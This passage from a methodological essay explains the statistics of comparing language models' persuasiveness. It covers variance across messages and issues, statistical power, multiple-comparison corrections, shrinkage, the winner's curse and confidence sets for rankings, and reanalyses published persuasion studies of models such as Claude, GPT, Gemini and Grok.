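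What doesn't cancel is a lead that changes from issue to issue. Model A might be much better than B at arguing about healthcare and no better at arguing about immigration. If ω (omega) is the standard deviation of the true gap across issues, and *J* is the number of issues, the full formula is

variance = 2*s*²/*n* + 2τ²/*k* + ω²/*J*

One way to estimate ω is from the 24-model study, where the scaling slope varied between issues with a standard deviation of 0.87 pp. If Claude 3 Opus has 300 billion parameters, it is 3.76 units larger than Qwen1.5-7B on the slope's logarithmic scale. The gap in their persuasiveness should therefore vary across issues with a standard deviation of 0.87 × 3.76, or about 3.3 pp. With ten issues, this variation adds a standard error of 1.0 pp. Neither more participants nor more messages about the same ten issues would reduce it.

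For two models of the same size, this calculation gives an ω of zero, which is too optimistic because one model might still be unusually good at arguing about a particular issue. The study's analysis had no separate term for that, so it would mostly have been included in the 3.42 for messages. If half of the variance attributed to messages belonged to combinations of model and issue, the limit for a contrast would be about 3.5 pp instead of 2.5. However many more messages the models wrote on the same ten issues, the limit would fall only to about 3.0 pp.

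The ten issues weren't a random sample either. Hackenburg and colleagues picked them from an earlier study, partly because people had proved persuadable on them and neither party's supporters were nearly unanimous, and balanced liberal and conservative positions. The formula treats the ten issues as random draws from a larger population, so its results apply at best to similar issues. People may be harder to persuade on abortion, for instance, and the differences between models might be smaller there.

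### Why conversations are different

Every conversation produces a new text, so an experiment with 2,000 conversations per model has 2,000 samples of what each model can write. Message variance therefore averages out along with the differences between people. Judd and colleagues point out that when each participant has their own stimulus, the analysis is the same as in an ordinary experiment that samples only people. The residual standard deviation of about 16 points in the conversational studies includes any variation in how persuasive the conversations were, so sample sizes calculated from it need no correction for messages.

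Giving each participant a new text adds little variation to the responses. In the 24-model study, it would have raised the residual standard deviation from 27 to √(27² + 3.42²), or 27.2 points. With 2,400 people per model, each reading a different message, the standard error of a contrast would have been 0.79 pp instead of 1.18 pp. The actual design, with about 80 readers per message, was only as precise as one with about 1,070 people per model, each reading a different message. Even with unlimited readers, 30 messages per model would estimate a model's general persuasiveness no more precisely than 1,900 people each reading a different message.

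Researchers can get this advantage without conversations. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages live, tailored to individual users. But nobody can check live messages before people read them. A compromise is to write several hundred messages in advance, which can be scored quickly by using a model. In the 24-model study, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 96% of the time when scoring messages for task completion.

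More conversations don't add issues, however. If the gap between two models varies across issues with a standard deviation of 3 pp, that variation alone would give an experiment with ten issues, like the first conversations in study 1 of the largest experiment, a standard error of at least 0.95 pp. The minimum would be 0.11 pp with the 697 issues used in studies 2 and 3, and 2.1 pp with only two issues, as in a ranking discussed in a later section.

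The choice of prompts limits a comparison in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4's lead over GPT-4.1 in Chen and colleagues' first experiment was much larger with one prompt than with the other. More conversations would measure both leads more precisely without showing what the lead would be under a third prompt. The three prompts in the 24-model study were different wordings of the same simple request for a persuasive argument. Using several wordings guards against unusual output from a model in response to one phrase, but it can't show how the models would compare if the instructions asked for personal stories or statistics.

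### When the tested messages or issues are all that matters

Treating materials as fixed is sometimes correct. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post, notes that in some situations the problem doesn't arise and in others the right approach is debatable. If a campaign is choosing which of two finished leaflets to print, the leaflets are not a sample from a larger set. If a referendum is about one policy, the researchers do not need to generalise to other policies. In these cases fixed effects are correct and give narrower intervals, and adding a variance term for messages or issues would waste information.

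In the comparison between Claude 3 Opus and Qwen1.5-7B, statistical power depends heavily on the claim being tested. The last column gives the power to detect the 4.7 percentage point gap that the scaling slope predicts.

| What the claim covers | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference | Power to detect 4.7 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 60 messages | 1.55 pp | 4.3 pp | 85% |
| Any messages by these models on these ten issues | 1.8 pp | 5.0 pp | 75% |
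| Any messages by these models on similar issues | 2.1 pp | 5.8 pp | 63% |

The first row repeats the calculation from the previous section, which is right only for someone interested in those particular texts. Few people are, since anyone who uses either model will get new texts. There is a stronger case for treating issues as fixed. An evaluation that always uses the same list of policies can track whether new models do better on that list, and the second row is enough for that. But a claim that small models are about as persuasive as large ones, if it names no issues, needs the third row. In that row, the study had a more than one in three chance of missing the gap its own slope predicts.

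## How small samples and many comparisons create false differences

An experiment with low power usually misses a real difference between two models. When it does detect one, it almost always overestimates the difference. When researchers test many pairs of models, some pairs will differ significantly by chance even if every model is equally persuasive.

### Errors of sign and magnitude

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two ways a statistically significant estimate can be wrong. In an error of sign, the estimate is in the wrong direction, for example showing model B as more persuasive when A is. In an error of magnitude, the estimate is far from the true size. They measure this with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true difference.

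Suppose model A is truly 1 pp more persuasive than model B, and an experiment has 300 people per arm and a residual standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error is 1.22 pp, so an estimate has to be at least 2.4 pp from zero to be significant. The experiment's power is

power = [1 − Φ(1.96 − *D*/SE)] + Φ(−1.96 − *D*/SE)

where *D* is the true difference, SE is the standard error and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard normal distribution is below *x*. The first term is the chance that A comes out significantly ahead, here 12.6%. The second is the chance that B does, 0.3%. Power is therefore about 13%, and about 2% of the significant results favour the wrong model.

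The larger problem here is that any significant estimate exaggerates the true difference, by a factor of at least 2.4 and by a factor of three on average. The next table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes.

| People per arm | Power to detect 1 pp | Smallest significant estimate | Average size of significant estimates | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
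| 100 | 8% | 4.2 pp | 5.1 pp | 10% |
| 300 | 13% | 2.4 pp | 3.0 pp | 2% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 1.3 pp | 1.8 pp | 0.1% |
| 3,500 | 80% | 0.7 pp | 1.1 pp | almost none |

The experiment is unbiased at every sample size. If researchers repeated it many times and averaged all the estimates, they would get the true difference of 1 pp. The exaggeration appears only when researchers, journals or readers consider just the significant results.

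For example, if the true effect of personalisation is 0.43 pp, as in the largest conversational study, the significant estimates from experiments with 500 people per arm would average about 2.4 pp, more than five times the true effect. In about one in eight of those estimates, personalisation would appear to make models less persuasive.

Gelman and Carlin recommend doing this calculation after a study as well as before it, with a true difference taken from outside evidence, because using the study's own estimate would be circular. If researchers found a significant gap of 3 pp with 300 people per arm and planned a follow-up to detect 3 pp, the usual formula would give about 390 people per arm. If the true gap were 1 pp, the follow-up would have only 15% power. It would probably find no significant difference, which would seem to contradict the first study.

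Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study that reported a 17-percentage-point difference in women's voting preferences between parts of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of about 8 points. They considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference, because voters' preferences moved very little during that campaign. If the true difference were 2 points, a significant result from such a study would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and exaggerate the difference almost tenfold.

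There is still little outside evidence on differences between language models, but a true gap of 1 percentage point is a reasonable assumption, given how much models of the same size differed in the 24-model study. If the true gap were 3 percentage points, like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o, an experiment with 300 people per arm would have 69% power, and its statistically significant estimates would be only about 20% too large.

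### Ten identical models

Suppose ten models are equally persuasive, and 300 people talk with each. Each model's average has a standard error of 0.87 pp from sampling alone. Over many runs of this experiment, the highest and lowest of the ten estimates would be 2.7 pp apart on average. For two models chosen in advance, a difference of 2.4 pp is statistically significant. If researchers applied that threshold to the best and worst models, they would typically find a significant difference.

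| Identical models | Pairs | Average gap between highest and lowest | Chance that at least one pair is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 pp | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 pp | 12% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.0 pp | 29% |
| 10 | 45 | 2.7 pp | 63% |
| 20 | 190 | 3.2 pp | 92% |

The last column shows the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, give a rate of about 90% for ten groups, using the formula 1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴⁵. They note that this formula assumes the 45 tests are independent. Comparisons between ten models are not, because each model's participants are used in nine of them. If model A's participants happen to be unusually persuadable, all nine of A's comparisons shift together. False positives therefore tend to cluster in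 the same experiments, and fewer experiments have any than the formula predicts.

Recruiting more people does not make false positives less likely. With 3,000 people per model, the average gap between the highest and lowest estimates would shrink to 0.8 percentage points, but the threshold for significance would shrink by the same proportion, so the chance of at least one false positive among ten identical models would still be 63%.

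Chance also produces apparent scaling trends. If three models of different sizes are equally persuasive, their measured persuasiveness will still increase with size one time in six. If researchers test the models under four prompts, with different participants each time, the chance of seeing this pattern at least once rises to about 52%. A report that "persuasiveness increased with size" under one of the four prompts would therefore be almost no evidence of a real trend.

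Models are only one source of extra comparisons. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Multiple Comparisons*, a guide for social scientists who run experiments, also lists subgroups of participants, multiple outcomes and alternative analyses of the same data. Four models give six pairs, but comparing those pairs separately under each of eight prompts takes 48 tests. If there were no true differences, about 2.4 of those tests would be significant at the 5% level on average.

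### Four corrections applied to the same p-values

To see how the usual corrections work, suppose the invented experiment from the first section, with 450 people per arm, also included models C and D. The persuasive effects are 10.1 pp for C, 9.0 for A, 7.5 for B and 6.7 for D, and each contrast has a standard error of 1.0 pp. The table lists the six contrasts from smallest to largest p-value, with the threshold each p-value has to meet.

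| Contrast | Difference | p | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 3.4 pp | 0.0007 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| C and B | 2.6 pp | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| A and D | 2.3 pp | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| A and B | 1.5 pp | 0.13 | 0.0083 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| C and A | 1.1 pp | 0.27 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| B and D | 0.8 pp | 0.42 | 0.0083 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

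Without any correction, the first three contrasts are significant.

Bonferroni's correction keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0083 for six tests. Only the contrast between C and D passes. The 5% limit holds however the tests are related, although introductions to the method often say that it assumes independent tests. When tests overlap, as comparisons that share a model do, the correction is stricter than necessary.

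Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. It first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6. If that test passes, five remain, so the next p-value is compared with 0.05/5. Once a test fails, it and all later ones count as non-significant. Here the comparison between C and B passes at the second step (0.009 against 0.010), and the one between A and D fails at the third (0.021 against 0.0125).

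Tukey's method is designed for comparing every pair of arms. If all the arms were identical, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would exceed the method's threshold in only 5% of experiments. Any pair that differs by more than this threshold is significant. With four arms, the threshold is 2.57 standard errors, or 2.57 pp here, so the first two contrasts are significant. The threshold is slightly lower than Bonferroni's 2.64 pp because Tukey's method accounts for the arms that pairs share. In the experiment with ten identical models, it would be 3.9 pp instead of 2.4 pp.

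The last procedure controls a different kind of error, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed it in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. The procedure starts from the largest p-value and works down. The *k*th smallest of *m* p-values passes if it is at or below 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and once one passes, all the smaller ones count as significant too. The three contrasts with the largest p-values fail, but the contrast between A and D passes (0.021 against a threshold of 0.025), so the procedure keeps the same three differences as no correction.

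Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of a trial of a heart-attack treatment with 15 outcomes. Bonferroni's correction left three significant differences, and their procedure added a fourth, a lower death rate. Their proof covers independent tests, but comparisons that share an arm are not independent. Later work extended the result to some kinds of dependence, but for comparisons between pairs of models the guarantee is still less firm than Holm's or Tukey's.

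Which error rate to control depends on how much harm one false positive would do. If a company plans to announce that its model is safer because it persuades less than a competitor's, one false positive could invalidate the claim, so it makes sense to control the familywise error rate. If researchers are screening 50 prompts to choose which ones to test in a larger study, a few false positives are acceptable. EGAP notes that researchers commonly use the false discovery rate for exploration and the familywise error rate for confirmation. In its example of 50 simulated tests, half of them with no true effect, 25 results were significant without correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure kept 22, Holm's kept 11 and Bonferroni's kept 8.

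The choice of correction can also matter in real comparisons of models. Study 3 of the largest experiment compared four models, and its published effects and group sizes give rough p-values for the six pairs. Three pairs have p-values below 0.001, and the March version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 with p = 0.004. These four differences remain significant after every correction. GPT-4.5's lead over Grok-3 has a p-value between 0.01 and 0.015, which just misses significance under Bonferroni's and Tukey's methods but is significant under Holm's and Benjamini and Hochberg's. Holm's method does better than Tukey's here because it tests the clearest differences first and then corrects only for the few tests that remain.

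Every correction reduces power unless researchers recruit more people. The table shows how many people per arm an experiment needs to detect a 1-percentage-point difference between any given pair of arms with 80% power, when the residual standard deviation is 15 points.

| Models | Pairs | No correction | Tukey | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3,500 | 5,200 | 5,400 |
| 10 | 45 | 3,500 | 7,200 | 7,600 |
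| 20 | 190 | 3,500 | 8,700 | 9,100 |

The comparison of 20 models that required 70,000 participants in an earlier section therefore requires about 173,000 with Tukey's method. The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg procedures require a sample size between those for no correction and Bonferroni's, depending on how many of the other differences are large enough to detect. If half of the differences are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, its threshold is about 0.025, and detecting a difference of 1 pp requires about 4,300 people per arm.

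### Shrinking the estimates instead

All four corrections leave the estimates unchanged and make it harder to call them significant. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, argue for changing the estimates instead. They doubt that two treatments ever have exactly the same effect, so they see little point in guarding against claims of a difference when there is none. They worry more about getting the sign wrong or mistaking a tiny difference for a large one.

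Their alternative is a multilevel model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. If the ten estimates in an experiment vary no more than chance would produce, the model infers that the true effects are probably similar and pulls the estimates close together. If the estimates vary much more than that, it leaves them nearly where they were. For arms of equal size, the gap between two models becomes

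shrunken gap = raw gap × *v*/(*v* + *e*)

where *v* is the variance of the true effects across models and *e* is the sampling variance of one model's estimate. The number of standard errors between the gap and zero shrinks as well, by the square root of the same fraction.

In the invented experiment with four models, *e* is 15²/450, or 0.5. The four estimates have a variance of 2.3, so *v* is roughly 2.3 − 0.5, or 1.8, and every gap shrinks by about 22%. The gap between C and D falls from 3.4 to 2.7 pp. The same three contrasts remain significant, but the one between A and D only just does, at 2.04 standard errors. An estimate of *v* from four models is very imprecise. If *v* were 0.5 instead of 1.8, the gaps would halve and only the contrast between C and D would be significant.

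Gelman and colleagues tested a multilevel model with simulations based on coaching for a college entrance exam in eight schools. The true effects varied little compared with the noise. With ordinary comparisons, at least one difference between schools was significant in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the multilevel model, those figures were 5% and 89%. The model also missed many real differences because the data were too noisy to identify them.

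Ogle and colleagues tested whether this protection is reliable. They simulated 100 datasets for each of 2,016 combinations of sample size, number of groups and variation between groups, and fitted a multilevel model to each dataset. The familywise error rate exceeded 5% in about 73% of the combinations. The rate was never higher than with separate estimates for each group, and was often much lower, but the multilevel models controlled it reliably only when they pulled the estimates strongly together. The rate was higher when there were many groups or when the groups differed in size. Comparisons of language models often have many groups of different sizes, as study 1 of the largest experiment did.

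The 73% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. With only 100 datasets per combination, a true rate of exactly 5% would appear to exceed 5% nearly 40% of the time. Ogle and colleagues also made some groups exactly equal while drawing the others from a continuous distribution, which Gelman and colleagues consider unrealistic. But two versions of a model with almost identical post-training might come close to this situation.

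Gelman has also acknowledged limits. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), a post on his blog, states that the solution assumes a correct model of the data and a correct prior distribution of effects. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014), a post on another blog, quotes him as saying "now I spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons".

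Shrinkage is still a good default for a study that estimates the persuasiveness of many models, because its estimates are usually closer to the truth than unadjusted ones. A claim that one particular model beats another needs more care, and Holm's or Tukey's correction can test it without assuming how persuasiveness varies across models.

### The winner's curse

The highest estimate among a study's arms tends to be an overestimate, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *A graphical exploration of power, type S, and type M errors*, a blog post, quotes Ron Kohavi's description of a lucky experimenter who is "cursed by finding an inflated effect". Picking out the best result and reporting its estimate is enough to cause this bias, even without a significance test.

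If ten equally persuasive models are each tested on 300 people, the highest estimate is on average 1.3 pp above the true effect. The bias is smaller when the models really differ, because the highest estimate is then partly due to a more persuasive model and only partly due to chance. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.98 pp, as the 24-model study estimated for models of the same size, the highest estimate is still about 0.9 pp too high.

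Hackenburg and colleagues faced a severe version of this problem when they estimated how persuasive a model could be with the best combination of all the features they tested. Study 3 alone had 128 combinations of model, reward modelling, prompt and personalisation, averaging about 140 conversations each. If all the combinations were equally persuasive, the highest of the 128 averages would be about 3.5 pp too high. Choosing the conversations in which people moved furthest would have been far worse, because it would mostly have selected people who were easily persuaded.

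They avoided this by choosing the conversations with one set of data and measuring their effect with another. They trained a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, to predict attitude change from the study, model, post-training method, prompt and personalisation. The prediction for each conversation came from a forest trained without it (an out-of-fold prediction). If Anna's attitude happened to move 40 points, that result could not help her conversation get selected. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and calculated how far people's attitudes had actually moved.

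The persuasive effect in those 500 conversations was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.5 pp, compared with 15.2 pp. With a residual standard deviation of 16 points, the sampling-error interval around the 15.9 pp estimate is roughly 14.4 to 17.4 pp, so the best conditions were clearly more persuasive than average. The forest may not have selected the single most persuasive condition, so the true maximum among the tested combinations could be higher.

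The same study's headline gain of 51% from post-training has no such protection, because it is the largest of several gains. The small Llama model gained more from reward modelling than the 405B version did, but chance could easily produce the difference (p ≈ 0.17). If both models truly gained the same amount, the best estimate of that gain would be about 2.4 percentage points, or a 41% increase for the small model. The 51% figure is therefore probably somewhat too high.

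### Combining studies does not solve the problem yet

Pooling studies could in principle give the precision that single experiments lack. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pools 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and every estimate compares models with human persuaders. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than the humans, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

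The individual results varied a lot around that average. The meta-analysis reports an I² of 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation between estimates reflects something other than sampling error. Neither the model, the format nor the subject significantly explained this variation when tested one at a time.

Those tests had very little power. The interval for Claude 3 models compared with GPT-4 models runs from −0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations, which implies a minimum detectable difference of about 0.29. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 27 points, this difference is almost 8 points on a 0–100 scale, more than twice the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o.

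When the researchers entered all three factors together, every coefficient became significant. Claude 3 models appeared less persuasive than GPT-4 models (p = 0.007), single messages less persuasive than conversations, and GPT-3 models more persuasive than GPT-4 models (p = 0.03). The combined analysis explained 82% of the variation between studies, but the researchers warn that it may overfit, describing chance features of these studies instead of general patterns.

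That risk is serious in this meta-analysis because each of its seven studies is the only one with its combination of model family, format and subject. The analysis estimates six coefficients from those seven combinations, so it was almost certain to fit well. The result that GPT-3 beats GPT-4 depends entirely on comparing one study of pro-vaccination messages with one study of health stories, and the two measured different outcomes. Every GPT-4 conversation in the meta-analysis comes from a single study with 600 participants.

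The paper is also inconsistent about how many estimates came from conversations, counting five in its description of the studies but four in its test of format. With only 12 estimates, reclassifying one could change the results.

Even with many more studies, comparisons against humans would be an indirect way to compare models, because a model can look weak when the people it competed with were unusually persuasive. For example, one of the studies compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for success. The meta-analysis is reasonable evidence that models and humans were about equally persuasive on average in the studies available by May 2025, but it cannot show which model or format persuades more.

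## When a ranking of models is supported

A ranking of four models is correct only if the first is more persuasive than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the fourth. An experiment can therefore show clearly that some models differ without supporting the order in which a chart lists them.

Suppose each of four models is truly 2 pp more persuasive than the next, and the residual standard deviation is 16 points. With about 1,000 people per model, each comparison between neighboring models has 80% power, but all three comparisons are significant in only about 46% of experiments. Getting all three in 80% of experiments takes about 1,500 people per model. Researchers who report whichever comparisons are significant need to correct for multiple tests, but those who state the full order in advance and claim it only if every comparison is significant don't, because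 a single nonsignificant result prevents the claim.

### Confidence sets for ranks

Most rankings are partly supported by the data. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows how to identify the supported parts by giving each item a confidence set, which contains every rank that the data can't rule out.

In the invented experiment with four models from the previous section, the first step is to calculate intervals for all six contrasts, wide enough that all six contain the true differences in 95% of experiments. With standard errors of 1.0 pp, Tukey's method gives intervals of ±2.57 pp. The second step is to count, for each model, how many others are significantly better (*b*) and how many are significantly worse (*w*). The model's rank out of four then lies between *b* + 1 and 4 − *w*.

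| Model | Persuasive effect | Significantly better models | Significantly worse models | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10.1 pp | none | B and D | 1 or 2 |
| A | 9.0 pp | none | none | 1 to 4 |
| B | 7.5 pp | C | none | 2 to 4 |
| D | 6.7 pp | C | none | 2 to 4 |

Model A came second, but its true rank could be anywhere from first to last. Either C or A could be the most persuasive. With four times as many participants and the same estimates, C and A would be in the top two places and B and D in the bottom two, but the order within each pair would still be unknown.

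Someone who cares about only one model, chosen in advance, needs only the three contrasts that involve it. The intervals are then slightly narrower, at 2.35 pp either way. Model A's lead over D is 2.3 pp, so the interval for that contrast still includes zero.

One way to measure the uncertainty in a ranking, the bootstrap, is to resample the participants many times and record how often each model comes first, second and so on. Mogstad and colleagues prove that this method fails when three or more items are tied, and that its coverage falls towards zero as the number of tied items grows. The estimates already differ by chance before resampling, so a model whose estimate is high by chance stays near the top in most of the resamples.

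Real league tables often look like the invented one. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes free software for these calculations and applies it to the 2018 PISA school tests. The United Kingdom ranks 13th of 37 countries in mathematics, but its true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could belong in the top five, but Colombia's last place is secure.

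Adding items usually makes a ranking less informative. Mogstad and colleagues could rank the 50 most populous American commuting zones by social mobility fairly well, but not all the zones together. Similarly, adding models to an experiment without adding participants makes every model's rank less certain.

### The order that Chen and colleagues report

Chen and colleagues ran the largest published comparison of late-2025 models, with 19,145 people in two studies. They conclude that Claude models are generally the most persuasive, GPT and Gemini models have similar effects, and Grok is consistently the least persuasive.

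The first study, in August 2025, compared Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Every model argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges, or against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The second study, in November, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on the same two issues, but each model argued against the participant's existing view. The table gives persuasive effects on the yes-or-no outcome in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

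| Study and position argued | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, for in-state tuition | 22.4 (1.4) | 20.9 (1.3) | 19.0 (1.3) | 18.8 (1.3) |
| 1, against the $15 wage | 15.9 (1.2) | 14.1 (1.2) | 11.7 (1.1) | 12.7 (1.1) |
| 2, for in-state tuition | 31.4 (2.3) | 25.2 (2.2) | 22.5 (2.3) | 19.1 (2.2) |
| 2, against in-state tuition | 7.1 (2.3) | 5.2 (2.4) | 9.1 (2.3) | 4.9 (2.3) |
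| 2, for the $15 wage | 20.1 (3.9) | 15.2 (3.9) | 17.5 (3.8) | 13.3 (3.6) |
| 2, against the $15 wage | 16.2 (1.5) | 13.4 (1.5) | 14.0 (1.5) | 10.2 (1.6) |
| 2, pooled by the researchers | 18.7 (5.1) | 14.7 (4.2) | 15.6 (2.9) | 11.8 (3.0) |

The first study also included a short campaign video by a human advocate of in-state tuition. It raised support by 13.5 pp (standard error 1.3), clearly less than even Grok 4 did. The video differed from the models in format as well as persuader, since it was under a minute long and viewers couldn't have their objections answered. The matching minimum wage video failed to load, so the researchers substituted an adjusted estimate from an earlier study.

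### Why contrasts should come before pooling

The pooled estimates in the last row look too uncertain to rank the models. Claude leads Grok by 6.9 pp, but the standard error of that lead is 5.9 pp, assuming the two estimates are independent.

Most of this uncertainty comes from variation in Claude's effect across the four combinations of issue and position (cells), which is unrelated to the difference between the models. The effect ranges from 7.1 to 31.4 pp. The researchers departed from their preregistered method and pooled the cells with a random-effects model, which treats them as a sample from a wider set of possible cells. The estimated standard deviation of Claude's true effects across cells is about 10 pp. With four cells, this contributes a standard error of 10/√4, or 5 pp, which is almost all of the published 5.1 pp.

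On immigration, Claude was clearly persuasive both for and against in-state tuition, yet the same calculation gives its pooled effect an interval from −4.5 to 43.1 pp. The interval is so wide because it covers effects that might occur in untested cells.

Every model was better at increasing support for in-state tuition than at reducing it, so most of the variation between cells cancels out when models are compared within each cell. In the second study, Claude's within-cell leads over Grok were 12.3, 2.2, 6.8 and 6.0 pp. Weighting these by their precision gives an average lead of 6.7 pp with a standard error of about 1.5 pp, a quarter of the earlier standard error. Allowing the lead to vary between cells raises the standard error only to about 2.1 pp.

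### Which steps of the order hold up

Chen and colleagues compare each model with the placebo group and publish no direct contrasts between models. The standard errors of the contrasts therefore have to come from other published figures. For the first study, they also report effects for each half of a model's arm, split by prompt. Halving an arm doubles the sampling variance of its mean but doesn't affect the placebo group's, so

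standard error of a contrast = √(2 × (SE²_half − SE²_whole))

On immigration, the typical standard errors are 1.74 pp for half an arm and 1.33 pp for a whole one, which gives 1.6 pp for a contrast. This method doesn't work for the second study, as explained below, so the figures for that study treat the published estimates as independent. This makes the standard errors somewhat too large.

The next table shows the contrasts averaged across cells. The five-point columns use the original agreement scale, where one point is a quarter of the scale's full range. An asterisk marks contrasts that remain significant after Tukey's correction for six pairs.

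| Contrast | Study 1, yes or no | Study 1, five-point | Study 2, yes or no | Study 2, five-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude minus Grok | 3.4 pp* | 0.12* | 6.7 pp* | 0.18* |
| Claude minus GPT | 3.8 pp* | 0.06 | 2.8 pp | 0.04 |
| Claude minus Gemini | 1.7 pp | 0.07 | 3.5 pp | 0.09 |
| Gemini minus GPT | 2.2 pp | 0.00 | −0.7 pp | −0.04 |
| Gemini minus Grok | 1.7 pp | 0.05 | 3.2 pp | 0.10 |
| GPT minus Grok | −0.4 pp | 0.06 | 3.8 pp | 0.14* |
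| Standard error | 1.1 pp | 0.03 | 1.5 pp | 0.04 |

Claude's lead over Grok is the only one that is significant in every column, and it has the same sign in all six cells on both outcomes. This part of the ranking is well supported, at least for these two issues.

Claude's first place is less secure. In the first study's yes-or-no results, Claude could rank first or second, and Gemini could rank anywhere from first to fourth. In the second study, either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 could be first instead. The standard errors there are cautious, and slightly smaller ones would make Claude's lead over Gemini 3 significant.

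Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 also depended on which position they argued. On the five-point scale, Claude was 0.31 points ahead when arguing for in-state tuition, but 0.15 behind when arguing against it and 0.11 behind when arguing for the higher wage. These gaps vary more than chance would produce (p ≈ 0.002). Chen and colleagues infer from the similar rankings on both issues that persuasive ability generalises across issues. The results support that inference reasonably well for Claude against Grok, but not for Claude against GPT.

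The evidence for Grok's last place comes mostly from the second study, where it had the lowest estimate in all four cells on both outcomes. If the models were equally persuasive, the chance that the same model would come last in all four cells on a given outcome is 1 in 64. In the first study, the order of Grok 4 and GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage depended on the outcome. Grok shifted 1.0 pp more people into opposing the increase, while GPT-4.1 moved answers 0.06 points further on the five-point scale. Neither difference is significant, so chance could explain the reversal.

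The data also don't establish whether GPT or Gemini is more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Flash led GPT-4.1 by 2.2 pp on the yes-or-no outcome, with an interval from about 0 to 4.3 pp, and the two were level on the five-point scale. "Similar" is a fair description of the estimates, but the models could still differ by several points.

The two studies also don't produce a single ranking of seven models, because only Grok 4 appeared in both and the second study's participants all started out disagreeing with the chatbot. Claude's lead over Grok was 3.3 pp larger for Sonnet 4.5 than for Sonnet 4, but the standard error of that difference is 1.9 pp, so it wouldn't establish that the newer Claude is more persuasive even if the participants had been comparable.

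### Does the information prompt help Claude and Grok but hurt GPT?

Chen and colleagues found no overall advantage for the information prompt over the plain prompt, but they report that it made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT much less so. In the first study, Claude's effect was 19.2 pp with the information prompt and 18.5 pp with the plain one. GPT-4.1's effect was 12.7 pp with the information prompt and 17.1 pp with the plain one.

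Each of these claims is about a difference between two halves of a model's arm, and such a difference has twice the standard error of the whole arm's mean. The table shows how much the information prompt added or removed.

| Model | Study 1, yes or no | Study 1, five-point | Study 2, yes or no | Study 2, five-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.7 pp | +0.09 | +3.1 pp | +0.15 |
| Gemini | +1.8 pp | +0.12 | −1.3 pp | +0.08 |
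| GPT | −4.4 pp | −0.10 | −7.8 pp | −0.20 |
| Grok | +0.8 pp | +0.03 | +3.1 pp | +0.14 |
| Standard error | 1.5 pp | 0.04 | 2.1 pp | 0.06 |

GPT's loss is significant in all four columns. In the researchers' own pooled figures, the loss in the second study is 9.4 pp, partly because their method gives more weight to a small cell in which GPT-5 did especially badly with the information prompt.

In the first study, Claude gained 0.7 pp, less than half the gain's standard error, and Grok gained about the same. In the second study both gained about 3 pp, but neither gain is clearly significant. Chen and colleagues' standard errors for each prompt would make both gains significant, but they are hard to reconcile with the ones for whole arms. When Grok argued against the higher wage, for example, the published standard error is 1.3 pp for each prompt but 1.6 pp for both combined, although the combined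 group is twice as large. The table instead uses twice the whole arm's standard error, which is slightly too cautious.

The evidence that the prompt helps Claude is stronger on the five-point scale, where the gain is significant in both studies. The scale also suggests that Gemini benefits about as much as Claude, and perhaps more than Grok. The prompt may have made people less opposed without turning them into supporters, and the yes-or-no outcome can't measure that change.

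A direct test of whether all four models respond alike to the prompt gives p ≈ 0.02 for the yes-or-no outcome in the first study and p < 0.001 in the second. The three models other than GPT don't differ significantly from each other in either study. So the data support the claim that the prompt's effect depends on the model, but mainly because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 respond differently from the rest.

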